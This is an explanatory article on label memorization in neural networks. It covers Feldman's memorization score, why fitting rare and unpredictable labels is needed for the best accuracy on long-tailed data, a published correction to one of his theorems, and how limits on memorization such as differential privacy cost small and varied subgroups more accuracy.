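# Label Memorization and Its Accuracy Cost on Rare Subgroups

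## What label memorization is and why it was a puzzle

A classifier memorizes the label of a training example when it gets that label right only because the example was in its training data. If it were retrained without the example, it would probably get the label wrong. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that courses usually teach memorization as the opposite of generalization. Yet modern neural networks memorize labels on a large scale, and Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an algorithm must do so to reach the best achievable accuracy on data with many rare cases. On such data, limiting memorization therefore lowers accuracy, and the loss can be greater for small or varied groups than for large, uniform ones.

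### Training, testing and overfitting

Supervised classification starts from a list of examples, each pairing an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "heron". A learning algorithm uses the list to produce a model, a function that assigns a label to any input. In a neural network, this function has a very large number of adjustable weights, and training changes them step by step until the predictions match the labels. Training error is the share of training examples that the trained model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples from the same source. The generalization gap is test error minus training error.

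Low training error alone doesn't show that a model will do well on new data. A lookup table that stores every training input with its label, and guesses on everything else, has zero training error but is useless. Overfitting is a less extreme version of this failure. The model fits accidents of its training sample, such as a dog mislabeled "cat", and does worse on new data as a result.

The remedies are collectively called regularization. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random outputs of a layer during training, and data augmentation adds copies of the training images that have been cropped or had their brightness changed. In the classical account, regularization balances fit against complexity. Fitting a mislabeled image takes a more complex model and doesn't help with any other image, so a well-tuned algorithm should not fit the wrong label.

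### Networks that fit everything

In practice, networks fit the mislabeled picture too. Feldman puts typical training accuracy on modern image and text datasets at 95–100%, even where test accuracy is only 50–80%. Large datasets inevitably contain wrong labels and pictures with no discernible feature of their class, and a network with near-perfect training accuracy has fitted most of them. Random forests and AdaBoost, two older methods that combine many simple classifiers, also reach their best test error on many problems while fitting the training data perfectly.

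*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), showed how far this capacity goes. They gave random labels to all the training pictures in two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), then trained ordinary networks without changing the settings. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so one might expect training to stall. The results below are for versions of Inception, an image network of the time.

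| Dataset | Labels | Regularizers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | none | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| ImageNet | random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks learned nothing from the random labels that carried over to new pictures. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Regularization at ordinary strength barely interfered with fitting, except that AlexNet, an older network, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad ones. Evidently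 a network can learn whatever pattern remains while fitting the exceptions by brute force.

This was awkward for learning theory. The usual guarantees bound test error by training error plus a penalty for the capacity of the model family. One such penalty, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can match random labels. For labels $\sigma_i$ that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and a family $\mathcal{H}$ of models, it is

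$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

A family that can fit any labeling has a complexity of 1, the maximum, and the guarantee becomes empty.

Much of the research that followed asked why networks with so much capacity do well on real data. A common answer is that the training procedure favors simple solutions among all those that fit. Feldman asked instead why networks fit examples whose labels cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. A preference for simple solutions does not explain why training error is near zero while test error stays large. Other researchers had proved that perfect fitting can be harmless, but in the settings their proofs cover, some algorithm that does not fit every example does at least as well, so the proofs give no reason to expect the best classifiers to fit everything.

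### The memorization score

Answering the question required a definition of memorization, and Feldman supplied one. Let $S$ be a dataset of $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, let $A$ be the learning algorithm, and let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the dataset without example $i$. Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights, so the same data can produce different models $h$. The memorization score of example $i$ is

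$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Suppose the training data include a heron photographed from directly below, and 95 of 100 networks trained on the full data label the picture "heron", but only 10 of 100 trained without that picture do. The score is then about 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A standard side view of a heron might have probabilities of 0.99 with the picture in the training data and 0.98 without it, for a score of 0.01. Networks trained on both pictures fit both, so the difference appears only when networks are retrained without them. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The definition allows negative scores, though Feldman does not expect them for most practical algorithms.

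Subtracting each probability from 1 turns accuracy into error, and the definition rearranges to

$$\Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)\neq y_i] = \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)\neq y_i] - \mathrm{mem}(A,S,i).$$

An algorithm's error on a training example equals the error it would have if trained without that example, minus the example's memorization score. For the heron from below, the error is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

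This identity implies that an algorithm can fit unpredictable labels only by memorizing them. Suppose a label is chosen uniformly at random from ten classes. Any algorithm trained without the example will be wrong about it 90% of the time on average, so the first term on the right is 0.90 and only the score can lower the training error. If an algorithm's scores never exceeded 0.5, it would get such labels wrong at least 40% of the time, even in training. The correct label of a rare object is also unpredictable if nothing else in the data resembles it, or if the pattern that would reveal it is too hard to compute.

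A second identity follows from averaging the first over the whole dataset. A model trained on $S^{\setminus i}$ has had no contact with example $i$, so for that model the example is as good as a test example. Write $P$ for the distribution that the data come from, $\mathrm{err}_P$ for test error and $\mathrm{err}_S$ for training error. Averaging over all examples and over random draws of the dataset gives

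$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim P^{n-1}}\left[\mathrm{err}_P(A,S')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^n}\left[\mathrm{err}_S(A,S)\right].$$

The average score is therefore the expected generalization gap, except that the test error belongs to models trained on $n-1$ examples instead of $n$. Feldman puts that difference at typically less than $1/n$. (The lemma in Feldman's paper has the two terms on the right the wrong way round; the introduction states the relation correctly in words.)

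Applying the identity to the table above gives an average memorization score of roughly 0.90 for CIFAR-10 with random labels, 0.14 for CIFAR-10 with true labels, and 0.40 for ImageNet with true labels and no regularizers. Memorization of real labels is therefore substantial, but these averages don't show how it is distributed across examples. An average of 0.40 could mean that two in five labels are memorized completely or that every label is memorized somewhat. Distinguishing these cases requires estimates for individual examples, which Feldman and Zhang later made.

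Some researchers have equated memorization with overfitting because the average score equals the gap. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) argue against this in *SoK*, a survey of definitions of memorization. The gap is a single number for a whole model, so it cannot be used to identify which examples the model memorized. Overfitting also means that performance on new data gets worse, whereas memorizing a particular example can improve it.

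In its more familiar sense, "memorization" means reproducing training examples almost verbatim. Generative models, which produce text or images, often do this, with obvious risks to privacy. Label memorization is narrower. A high score means that the class a model assigns to one input depends on one training example. It doesn't imply that anyone could recover that example from the model's weights. Reproduction can also happen with unlabeled data.

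### Long tails, subpopulations and subgroups

How much this matters for accuracy depends on how often correct labels are unpredictable, which depends on how much of the data is rare. A distribution is long-tailed when its rare items together make up a substantial share of the data. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 1,000 items, the most common one accounts for 13% of the data. The 900 least common together account for 31%, though each accounts for less than 0.14%. If each item were instead half as common as the one before, all the items after the tenth would make up only about 0.1% of the data, and a classifier could ignore them.

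Object counts in photographs are much closer to the Zipf case. SUN is a collection of pictures of places, from bedrooms to rice paddies, in which annotators outlined and named the objects. Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014), in *SUN Database*, counted 326,582 labeled objects in 5,650 categories. The average was 58 per category, but there were 12,839 chairs and a single xylophone, and the counts roughly follow a Zipf law. Seven volunteers also noted every half hour what kind of place they were in, for 284 hours in all. Their time was similarly skewed across 54 kinds of place, which suggests that the skew in the photographs does not come only from what people choose to photograph and label. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), a study of fine-grained classification, shows a similar skew in image counts for birds, trees and a broad range of other species, with many images for a few classes and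 few for most.

Balancing the classes does not remove the tail, because each class has its own tail. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, sorted the buses and people in PASCAL, a different image collection, by which of their marked points were visible, which roughly indicates viewpoint and pose. A few patterns were common and many were rare. For example, most people in photographs are standing, but the rest are in many different unusual poses.

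Feldman models these clusters within a class as subpopulations. A subpopulation is a small cluster of similar inputs with the same label, such as one bird species seen from one angle, and a dataset may contain thousands. Subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, since similarity depends on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. The counts of chairs and poses therefore make a long tail of subpopulations plausible but don't measure it.

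A subgroup is a part of the data for which people report accuracy separately, such as a class or a demographic group. It is much larger than a subpopulation and usually contains many of them. In a set of skin photographs for diagnosis, patients over 70 could be a subgroup, while close-ups of one type of lesion on the scalp could be a subpopulation. A subgroup can be small, or it can be varied, meaning that it has many subpopulations for its size, and it can have either property without the other.

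### Pruning and differential privacy

Pruning, a common form of compression, can restrict memorization, as regularization can. It shrinks a trained network by setting many of its weights to zero, usually to save memory and computing time. In Feldman's deliberately simplified account, compression and regularization should limit the memorization score because both penalize the use of capacity, and fitting a label that the rest of the data does not predict uses capacity. If the penalty exceeds the gain in training accuracy, the model does not fit the label. At the settings Zhang and colleagues used on ImageNet, the penalty was evidently low.

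Differential privacy limits memorization by design. Its purpose is to protect the people behind the data, since an attacker with access to a model can often work out whether a given record was in the training set. An algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and for any set $M$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(S') \in M] + \delta.$$

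Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ is a stricter guarantee. Definitions vary on whether "differ" means that one example is replaced or deleted. If it means deleted, and $M$ is the set of models that label example $i$ correctly, the inequality compares the same two probabilities as the memorization score. For the heron from below, the probability without the example was 0.10. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the probability with it can be at most 0.10 × 2.72, or about 0.27, so the score can be at most 0.17, compared with 0.85 for the unrestricted networks. Feldman shows that even a much weaker guarantee, which covers a change to a single label and protects only the prediction on a single input, restricts memorization. At $\varepsilon = 8$, however, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is nearly 3,000, and the inequality puts practically no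 limit on the heron's score.

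## Why the best accuracy requires fitting labels that cannot be predicted

Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs contains exactly one heron seen from directly below. Such views might make up about one in 50,000 of all photographs, in which case a model that has fitted the label has a good chance of getting the next one right. The photograph might instead be a fluke that will practically never recur, in which case fitting its label gains nothing. An algorithm cannot tell from one example which case it has. Feldman argues that it therefore has to fit both kinds, because skipping the flukes means skipping the useful rare cases too.

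How much accuracy an algorithm loses by ignoring singletons, the examples that are the only one of their kind in the training set, depends on the mix of rare cases and outliers. In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from $n/2$ rare cases with a frequency of $1/n$ each, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The other half comes from $n^2/2$ outliers with a frequency of $1/n^2$ each. For $n$ = 50,000, there are 25,000 rare cases and 1.25 billion outliers. A training set will then contain about 9,200 of the rare cases exactly once, along with about 25,000 outliers, nearly all of them once. A singleton therefore has a 27% chance of being a useful rare case. An algorithm that ignores all singletons avoids fitting about 25,000 useless labels, but also gives up labels that apply to 18% of future data.

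### The model

The basic model has $N$ points and no notion of distance between them. Each point stands for a whole subpopulation, so it can appear in the data many times. (Photographs never repeat exactly, and Feldman needs further assumptions to cover them.)

A random process sets up each learning problem. For every point, it picks a frequency at random from a fixed list $\pi$, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 1. Separately, it picks the correct labels from a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible labelings. It then draws $n$ training examples, choosing each point with probability equal to its frequency and attaching the correct label. The algorithm may be given the list and the prior, but not which point received which frequency.

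The prior determines how predictable the labels are. If every labeling is equally likely, the labels of other points carry no information about a new point's label, so fitting a singleton means memorizing its label. Under other priors, an algorithm may be able to infer some labels from the rest of the data.

Feldman averages the error on new data over all these random choices. The benchmark is the lowest average error that any algorithm could achieve from the same training data. It can be well above zero, since every algorithm has to guess the labels of points outside the training data.

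### What an unfitted label costs

A model's error is the total frequency of the points it gets wrong. The process picks frequencies and labels separately, so the labels in a dataset $S$ give no information about the frequencies. The expected contribution of a point $x$ to the error is therefore its expected frequency given the data, $q_x(S)$, times the probability that the model gets it wrong.

For points in the training data, the correct label is known, and the best algorithm makes no errors on them. For unseen points, the best algorithm predicts whichever label is most probable, and no other algorithm can do better. Let $e_x$ be the probability that algorithm $A$ gets an observed point $x$ wrong. Then

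$$\mathrm{err}(A \mid S) - \mathrm{opt}(S) \;\ge\; \sum_{x \text{ in } S} q_x(S)\, e_x .$$

The left side is the excess error of $A$ on this dataset. The two sides are equal if $A$ predicts as well as possible on unseen points. Every observed point has a positive expected frequency, so failing to fit any label adds to the excess error. The best algorithm doesn't need the list $\pi$, because fitting every observed label is optimal whatever the frequencies are.

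To put numbers on this, Feldman looked for a formula for the expected frequency of a point seen $\ell$ times. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a single point before any data comes in. The probability of seeing that point in $\ell$ particular places in the sample and nowhere else is $\alpha^\ell (1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$. Bayes' rule weights each possible frequency by this probability, and the resulting average is

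$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}.$$

Theorem 2.3, the main result of Feldman's paper, puts $\tau_\ell$ in place of $q_x(S)$. If $m_\ell$ is the expected number of distinct points that appear $\ell$ times in $S$ and that $A$ gets wrong, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{err}(A \mid S) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt}(S) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \tau_\ell\, m_\ell .$$

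For singletons the price is $\tau_1$ per unfitted label.

### An error in the theorem and its repair

Theorem 2.3 is false as stated. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) found the mistake and gave a counterexample in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*. The formula for $\tau_\ell$ uses only the number of times a single point appears. An algorithm also has access to the counts of all the other points, which can provide extra information because the frequencies must add up to 1.

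Feldman's proof assumes that once the frequency of one point is fixed, the others behave like fresh draws from the list, rescaled to fill the remainder. For example, with three points and the list ¼, ¼, ½, the first point can end up with a frequency of exactly ½ only if it drew ½ and the other two drew ¼ each. Those two are then equally common, whereas fresh draws could have made one twice as common as the other.

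In the counterexample, an algorithm receives three samples drawn from these three points. It fits every sample, except that when one point appears twice and another once, it mislabels the point that appears once. According to the theorem, this mistake increases the error by 0.3317, but the true increase is 0.3302, so the excess error is smaller than the supposed minimum.

That discrepancy is tiny, but Assylbekov and Takhanov show that others are large. They again use three points, with a list of two very small weights and one large one, and an algorithm that errs on the singleton only when a single other point accounts for all the remaining samples. The singleton's count alone leaves open the possibility that all three points are equally common, but the full sample makes that very unlikely. With 32 samples, $\tau_1$ overstates the loss of accuracy from the error by a factor of about 1,235,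 and the factor grows exponentially with the number of samples. No constant correction to the formula can therefore make the theorem hold for every list and every algorithm. These are worst cases, however. The list changes with the sample size, and as that size grows, the samples on which the algorithm errs become rarer and both the claimed and the true loss of accuracy shrink toward zero.

The inequality with $q_x(S)$ is unaffected, so the best algorithm still has to fit every label. Assylbekov and Takhanov also show that $\tau_\ell$ is a weighted average of the correct costs. It misleads only when an algorithm's errors are concentrated on samples where the true cost is below average. Suppose instead that an algorithm gets every singleton wrong with probability at least $e$, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Its excess error is then at least $e \cdot W$ on average, where $W$ is the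 expected total frequency of the singletons:

$$W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x \text{ seen once}} q_x(S)\Big] = nN \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons}].$$

An algorithm that ignores singletons and guesses their labels is a case of this kind, so Feldman's figures for such algorithms still hold after the correction.

### The size of the effect for a Zipf distribution

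Feldman's main numerical example is a Zipf distribution with $N$ = 50,000 points and $n$ = 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples (some 8,500) are singletons. Each singleton an algorithm fails to fit raises its error by about $0.47/n$ on average, roughly five times the rarest point's frequency of $0.09/n$.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the labels are unpredictable. The best algorithm has an error of about 15%, all of it from guessing on points it has never seen. An algorithm that also guesses on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher. With two classes, a guess is right half the time, so the lowest error is 8.5% and guessing on singletons adds 4 points.

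Like the networks that seemed puzzling, the best algorithm in the ten-class case has no training error and a test error of 15%. Its memorization score is 0.9 for each singleton and zero for points seen more than once, since removing one copy leaves another. No algorithm can do better, even though its generalization gap of 15 points would suggest severe overfitting by the textbook standard.

A short formula reproduces these figures. It does not appear in Feldman's paper but follows from the definition of $W$. Let $H = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, so that the $i$-th most common point has frequency $1/(iH)$. For simplicity, shuffle the list of frequencies among the points instead of drawing from it independently, which makes little difference here. The factor $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is close to $e^{-n\alpha}$, and an integral can stand in for the sum over points:

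$$W \approx \int_1^N \frac{n}{x^2H^2}\, e^{-n/(xH)}\,dx = \frac{1}{H}\left(e^{-n/(NH)} - e^{-n/H}\right) \approx \frac{e^{-n/(NH)}}{H}.$$

The second exponential is negligible when $n$ is much larger than $H$. With $N = n$ = 50,000, $H$ is 11.4 and $W$ is 8.0%. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/(number of classes), so the loss is 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2 points for ten classes and 0.5 × 8.0 = 4.0 points for two.

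The formula also gives the loss for other sizes.

| Points ($N$) | Samples ($n$) | Frequency of singletons ($W$) | Loss with ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 8.0% | 7.2 points |
| 1 million | 1 million | 6.5% | 5.8 points |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 4.5% | 4.0 points |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 3.6% | 3.3 points |
| 50,000 | 5 million | 0.001% | 0.001 points |

Collecting more data removes the problem only if the number of distinct points stays fixed, so that eventually even the rarest one appears several times. If larger datasets keep adding new rare cases, the loss persists. Feldman describes the loss as bounded below by a constant for a Zipf distribution with $N \ge n$. That is slightly too strong, because by this formula the loss cannot exceed $1/H$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. But it shrinks slowly, since $H$ grows only logarithmically with $N$. Going from 50,000 points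 to a billion cuts the loss by less than half.

### When some labels are wrong

So far every training label has been correct. Feldman's Theorem 2.4 shows that fitting every singleton can still be the best policy when some labels are wrong. What matters is whether the observed label is more likely to be correct than any other. For a singleton $x_i$ with observed label $y_i$, define the confidence margin as

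$$\mathrm{conf}_i = \max\left\{0,\; \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid S] - \max_{y \neq y_i} \Pr[f(x_i)=y \mid S]\right\},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the true label. (Equation 5 of Feldman's paper prints "min" for the outer "max", which would make every margin zero or negative and the theorem empty.) Failing to fit the singleton then costs at least its expected frequency times this margin. Theorem 2.4 uses $\tau_1$ for the expected frequency, so it needs the same repair as Theorem 2.3.

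If 20% of the labels in the ten-class Zipf example are replaced with random ones, 18% of the labels end up wrong, because a tenth of the replacements are correct by chance. For any singleton, the observed label then has an 82% chance of being correct and each of the other nine has a 2% chance, which gives a margin of 0.80. Ignoring singletons now lowers accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 7.2. The best algorithm still fits every singleton, including about 1,500 with wrong labels, because it cannot identify them.

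This reasoning does not apply to examples with many similar neighbors. If one picture in a large cluster of herons is labeled "stork", the other labels reveal the mistake, and memorizing it can lower accuracy. Feldman believes that standard benchmarks have few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, and that practitioners have therefore ended up tuning their algorithms to memorize aggressively.

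### When ignoring singletons costs almost nothing

Singletons, however many there are, are worth fitting only if some of them come from points with frequencies near $1/n$, which are common enough to recur and rare enough to appear only once. Feldman's Lemma 2.6 bounds $\tau_1$ from below by $1/(5n)$ times the total frequency of points whose frequencies lie between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. This bound is loose. For the 50,000-point Zipf example, it gives about $0.03/n$, while the true value is $0.47/n$.

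Lemma 2.7 gives the converse. Suppose that no point has a frequency between $\theta \le 1/(2n)$ and $t/n$, where $t = \ln(1/(\theta\beta)) + 2$ and $\beta$ is the total frequency of the points below this gap. Then $\tau_1$ is at most $2\theta$. Points above the gap appear at least $t$ times on average, so they are hardly ever singletons. Nearly all singletons come from below the gap, where each point is too rare to affect accuracy much.

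For example, suppose 17% of the data consists of one-off oddities, each with a frequency of $1/(2n^2)$, and every other point is common enough to appear at least 27 times on average in 50,000 samples. The training set then contains about 8,500 singletons, as many as in the Zipf case, but ignoring all of them adds at most 0.002 percentage points of error, compared with 7 there. Only the difference in the singletons' underlying frequencies makes fitting them worthwhile in the Zipf case and useless in this one.

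### Why standard bounds miss the effect

Learning theory's well-developed tools for deciding how closely to fit training data give the wrong answer on this problem. Feldman shows this with the distribution described at the start, half rare cases and half outliers, but now with two classes and unpredictable labels. The best algorithm has an error of about 34%, and the error of one that guesses on singletons is about 9 percentage points higher.

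A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of the inputs must hold even when all 1.25 billion points are equally common. In that case, 50,000 samples include almost none of them, and every algorithm has an error close to 50%. Such a guarantee therefore cannot distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one on the actual distribution.

The assumption that the algorithm knows the distribution is too strong. An algorithm that knew which points were outliers could skip them and lose less than $1/n$ in accuracy. It needs to fit them only because it doesn't know which points they are.

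Other bounds, such as those based on Rademacher complexity, use the training data itself. For an algorithm that memorizes some examples and guesses on the rest, memorizing one more singleton lowers the training error by $1/(2n)$ on average, because a guess would have been right half the time, but raises the complexity by $1/n$. Anyone who chose how much to memorize by minimizing such a bound would therefore memorize no singletons and lose 9 points of accuracy. Bounds based on average stability, which measures how much a prediction changes when an example is removed, lead to the same choice.

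A tighter bound of the same kind would not help. Any valid upper bound that ignores the prior on frequencies must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, in which case fitting singletons is useless. Feldman's analysis avoids this limitation by including the prior.

The benchmark in standard analyses is also a problem, because they compare an algorithm with the best predictor for the true distribution, which here makes no errors. Feldman notes that the usual Rademacher bounds are loose by a factor of at least two, and doubling an error of 34% gives 68%, which is worse than guessing. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra make a related point in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018). Bounds based on capacity or stability control the difference between training and test error. When training error is zero, that difference is the whole test error, which these methods are poorly suited to estimating.

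### Necessary or merely harmless

Much of the other theoretical work on perfect fitting is about when it does no damage. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied a model with more parameters than examples, so that many parameter settings fit the data exactly, noise included. They found that the smallest of these settings predicts almost as well as the true parameters only under certain conditions. In particular, there must be many directions in which the inputs barely vary. The noise then spreads across those directions, where it has little effect on new predictions. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, calculated the least damage that any perfect fit must do in such a model and found that this minimum falls toward zero as the number of features grows.

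These results explain how a model can fit noise and still generalize well, but not why it would need to fit noise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that decades-old frameworks already explain benign overfitting, and reproduces it with simple linear models. That may well be right, but it also leaves open whether the fitting is needed. Feldman argues that the best accuracy requires it when the data have a long tail.

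Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, proved a similar necessity result without relying on a long tail. They studied ordinary linear regression and measured memorization by training error alone. Suppose the model has twice as many parameters as examples, the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise in the training targets has a variance of 0.01. The true parameters would leave a training error of 0.01, since they do not fit the noise. By their formula, any estimator whose training error is above about 0.0002 predicts worse than the best one. The best estimator therefore fits nearly all the noise, but not all of it, since a perfect fit has a squared prediction error about 0.0004 higher than a lightly regularized one.

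Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, note that most proofs that memorization is necessary concern long-tailed or otherwise structured data. Their algorithm combines memorized labels with the usual method of picking the rule that makes the fewest training errors. The goal is to do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class, even if the true labels follow none of those rules. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as each input has one fixed correct label. When any two rules in the class disagree on only a limited number of inputs, halving the permitted excess error roughly doubles the number of examples the algorithm needs, whereas it quadruples the number under the classical guarantee. Memorization can therefore help on data without a long tail, but this does not prove that every good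 algorithm must memorize.

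## What a limit on memorization costs small and varied subgroups

The comparison so far is between an algorithm that fits every singleton and one that ignores them all. Regularization, pruning and private training usually fall in between because they make a model less likely to fit an unusual example without ruling it out. To describe such methods, Feldman calls an algorithm γ-memorization-limited if its memorization score never exceeds γ on any example of any dataset. Setting γ = 1 imposes no restriction, while at γ = 0 including an example in the training data can never make the model more likely to label it correctly.

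The definition is strict, because a single score above γ on any dataset violates it. The network that fitted 91% of random ImageNet labels despite dropout and weight decay had an average score of about 0.91, so ordinary regularization does not limit memorization to one half. Methods with uniform prediction stability, which can protect a model against tampered training data, do have a proven limit. Changing any one training example shifts their predictions on any input by at most γ, and Feldman notes that this implies the same limit on memorization.

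### From the limit to a loss of accuracy

The cost of such a limit follows from the identity that links an example's training error to its memorization score. For a singleton $x_i$, let $u_i$ be the error of the best guess at its label from the rest of the data:

$$u_i = 1 - \max_y \Pr[f(x_i) = y \mid \text{all other examples}].$$

Any algorithm trained without the singleton has an average error of at least $u_i$ on it. If including the singleton lowers that error by at most γ, the error is still at least $u_i - \gamma$. With ten equally likely classes and γ = ½, the error is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

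Feldman's Corollary 4.6 converts these mistakes into lost accuracy:

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x_i \text{ seen once}} \mathrm{conf}_i\,(u_i - \gamma)\Big].$$

The margin $\mathrm{conf}_i$ is 1 when all labels are correct. Because the corollary uses $\tau_1$, Assylbekov and Takhanov warn that the conversion needs a separate justification. When every labeling is equally likely, the repaired bound from the previous section provides this justification. Every singleton then has the same minimum error, whatever else is in the sample. With ten classes, the loss is therefore at least $(0.9 - \gamma)\,W$, where $W$ is the expected total frequency of the singletons.

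Rarity alone does not produce a loss. If the rest of the data predicts a singleton's label correctly 60% of the time, $u_i$ is 0.4, and an algorithm can fit the label with a memorization score of only 0.4. A limit of ½ then does not reduce accuracy. A small group whose rare cases follow the same rules as everyone else's could therefore lose less accuracy than a large group whose rare cases are unpredictable. Feldman's numerical cases exclude this possibility by making all labels equally unpredictable.

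### Three cases and two mixtures

The cases all have ten classes, a Zipf distribution over $N$ subpopulations, correct labels and γ = ½. Feldman computes them directly from the list of frequencies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$:

$$\mathrm{opt} = 0.9\sum_j \pi_j(1-\pi_j)^n, \qquad \text{added error} = 0.4\; n\sum_j \pi_j^2(1-\pi_j)^{n-1}.$$

The left-hand formula is the error from guessing on subpopulations that are missing from the training data. The right-hand one is $0.4\,W$.

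| Case | Subpopulations ($N$) | Examples ($n$) | Frequency of singletons ($W$) | Lowest possible error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3.7% | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Fewer examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.8% | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| More subpopulations | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.8% | 0.107 | 0.031 |

In the baseline case, the rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 1 in 45,000, so it appears 1.1 times on average in 50,000 examples. The training data therefore cover most of the tail. Subpopulations absent from the training data make up only 2.0% of future data, and guessing on them gives an error of 0.9 × 2.0% = 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, the rarest subpopulation appears 0.22 times on average, and absent subpopulations make up 12.6% of future data.

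Feldman then combines the cases into populations with two subgroups. In one mixture, five-sixths of the data comes from the baseline distribution and one-sixth from a separate distribution of the same shape, also with 5,000 subpopulations. A training set of 60,000 examples therefore has about 50,000 from the larger group and 10,000 from the smaller one. The groups share no subpopulations and their labels are independent, so data from one group doesn't help with the other, and each group's errors are those in the table. Although the groups differ only in size, the limit on memorization lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. The smaller group supplies a sixth of the data but about a third of the additional mistakes. The overall error, which a developer is most likely to look at, rises by only 1.8 points.

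In the other mixture, the two groups are the same size. The training set has 100,000 examples, about half from the baseline distribution and half from one with 25,000 subpopulations. The more varied group loses 3.1 points and the more uniform one loses 1.5, so losses can still be unequal when groups are equally represented in the training data.

A group's size and variety affect $W$ mainly through the number of examples per subpopulation, $n/N$. The approximation in the previous section gives $W$ as about $e^{-n/(NH)}/H$, where $H$ changes slowly. The small group and the varied group both have two examples per subpopulation, compared with ten in the baseline, and their losses are similar.

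The choice of γ scales the bound equally in every group, because the bound counts only singletons, so it does not affect these comparisons, as Feldman remarks. The smallest achievable loss scales equally only if γ is at least 0.45. At γ = ½, one example can raise the chance of a correct prediction from 0.1 to 0.6, and another from the same subpopulation can raise it to 1. At γ = 0.1, each example adds at most 0.1, so a subpopulation needs nine examples before the algorithm can always predict correctly. Extending the calculation to these repeated cases gives a minimum loss of 10.8 points for the larger group and 16.3 for the smaller one. The gap between the losses grows from 2 points to more than 5, but their ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.5. A strict limit therefore also affects subpopulations with several examples. In one experiment from *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization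 in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a regularizer meant to stop memorization left an image network unable to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures.

### Absolute and proportional losses

Whether the limit on memorization hurts the smaller group more depends on whether the increase in error is measured in percentage points or proportionally. The limit raises the smaller group's error from 11.3% to 14.9% and the larger group's from 1.8% to 3.3%, so the gap between them widens from 9.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Proportionally, however, the larger group's error rises much more, by 83% using Feldman's rounded figures (about 80% before rounding), compared with 31% for the smaller group. As a result, the smaller group's error is 4.5 times the larger group's with the limit, down from 6.2 times without it.

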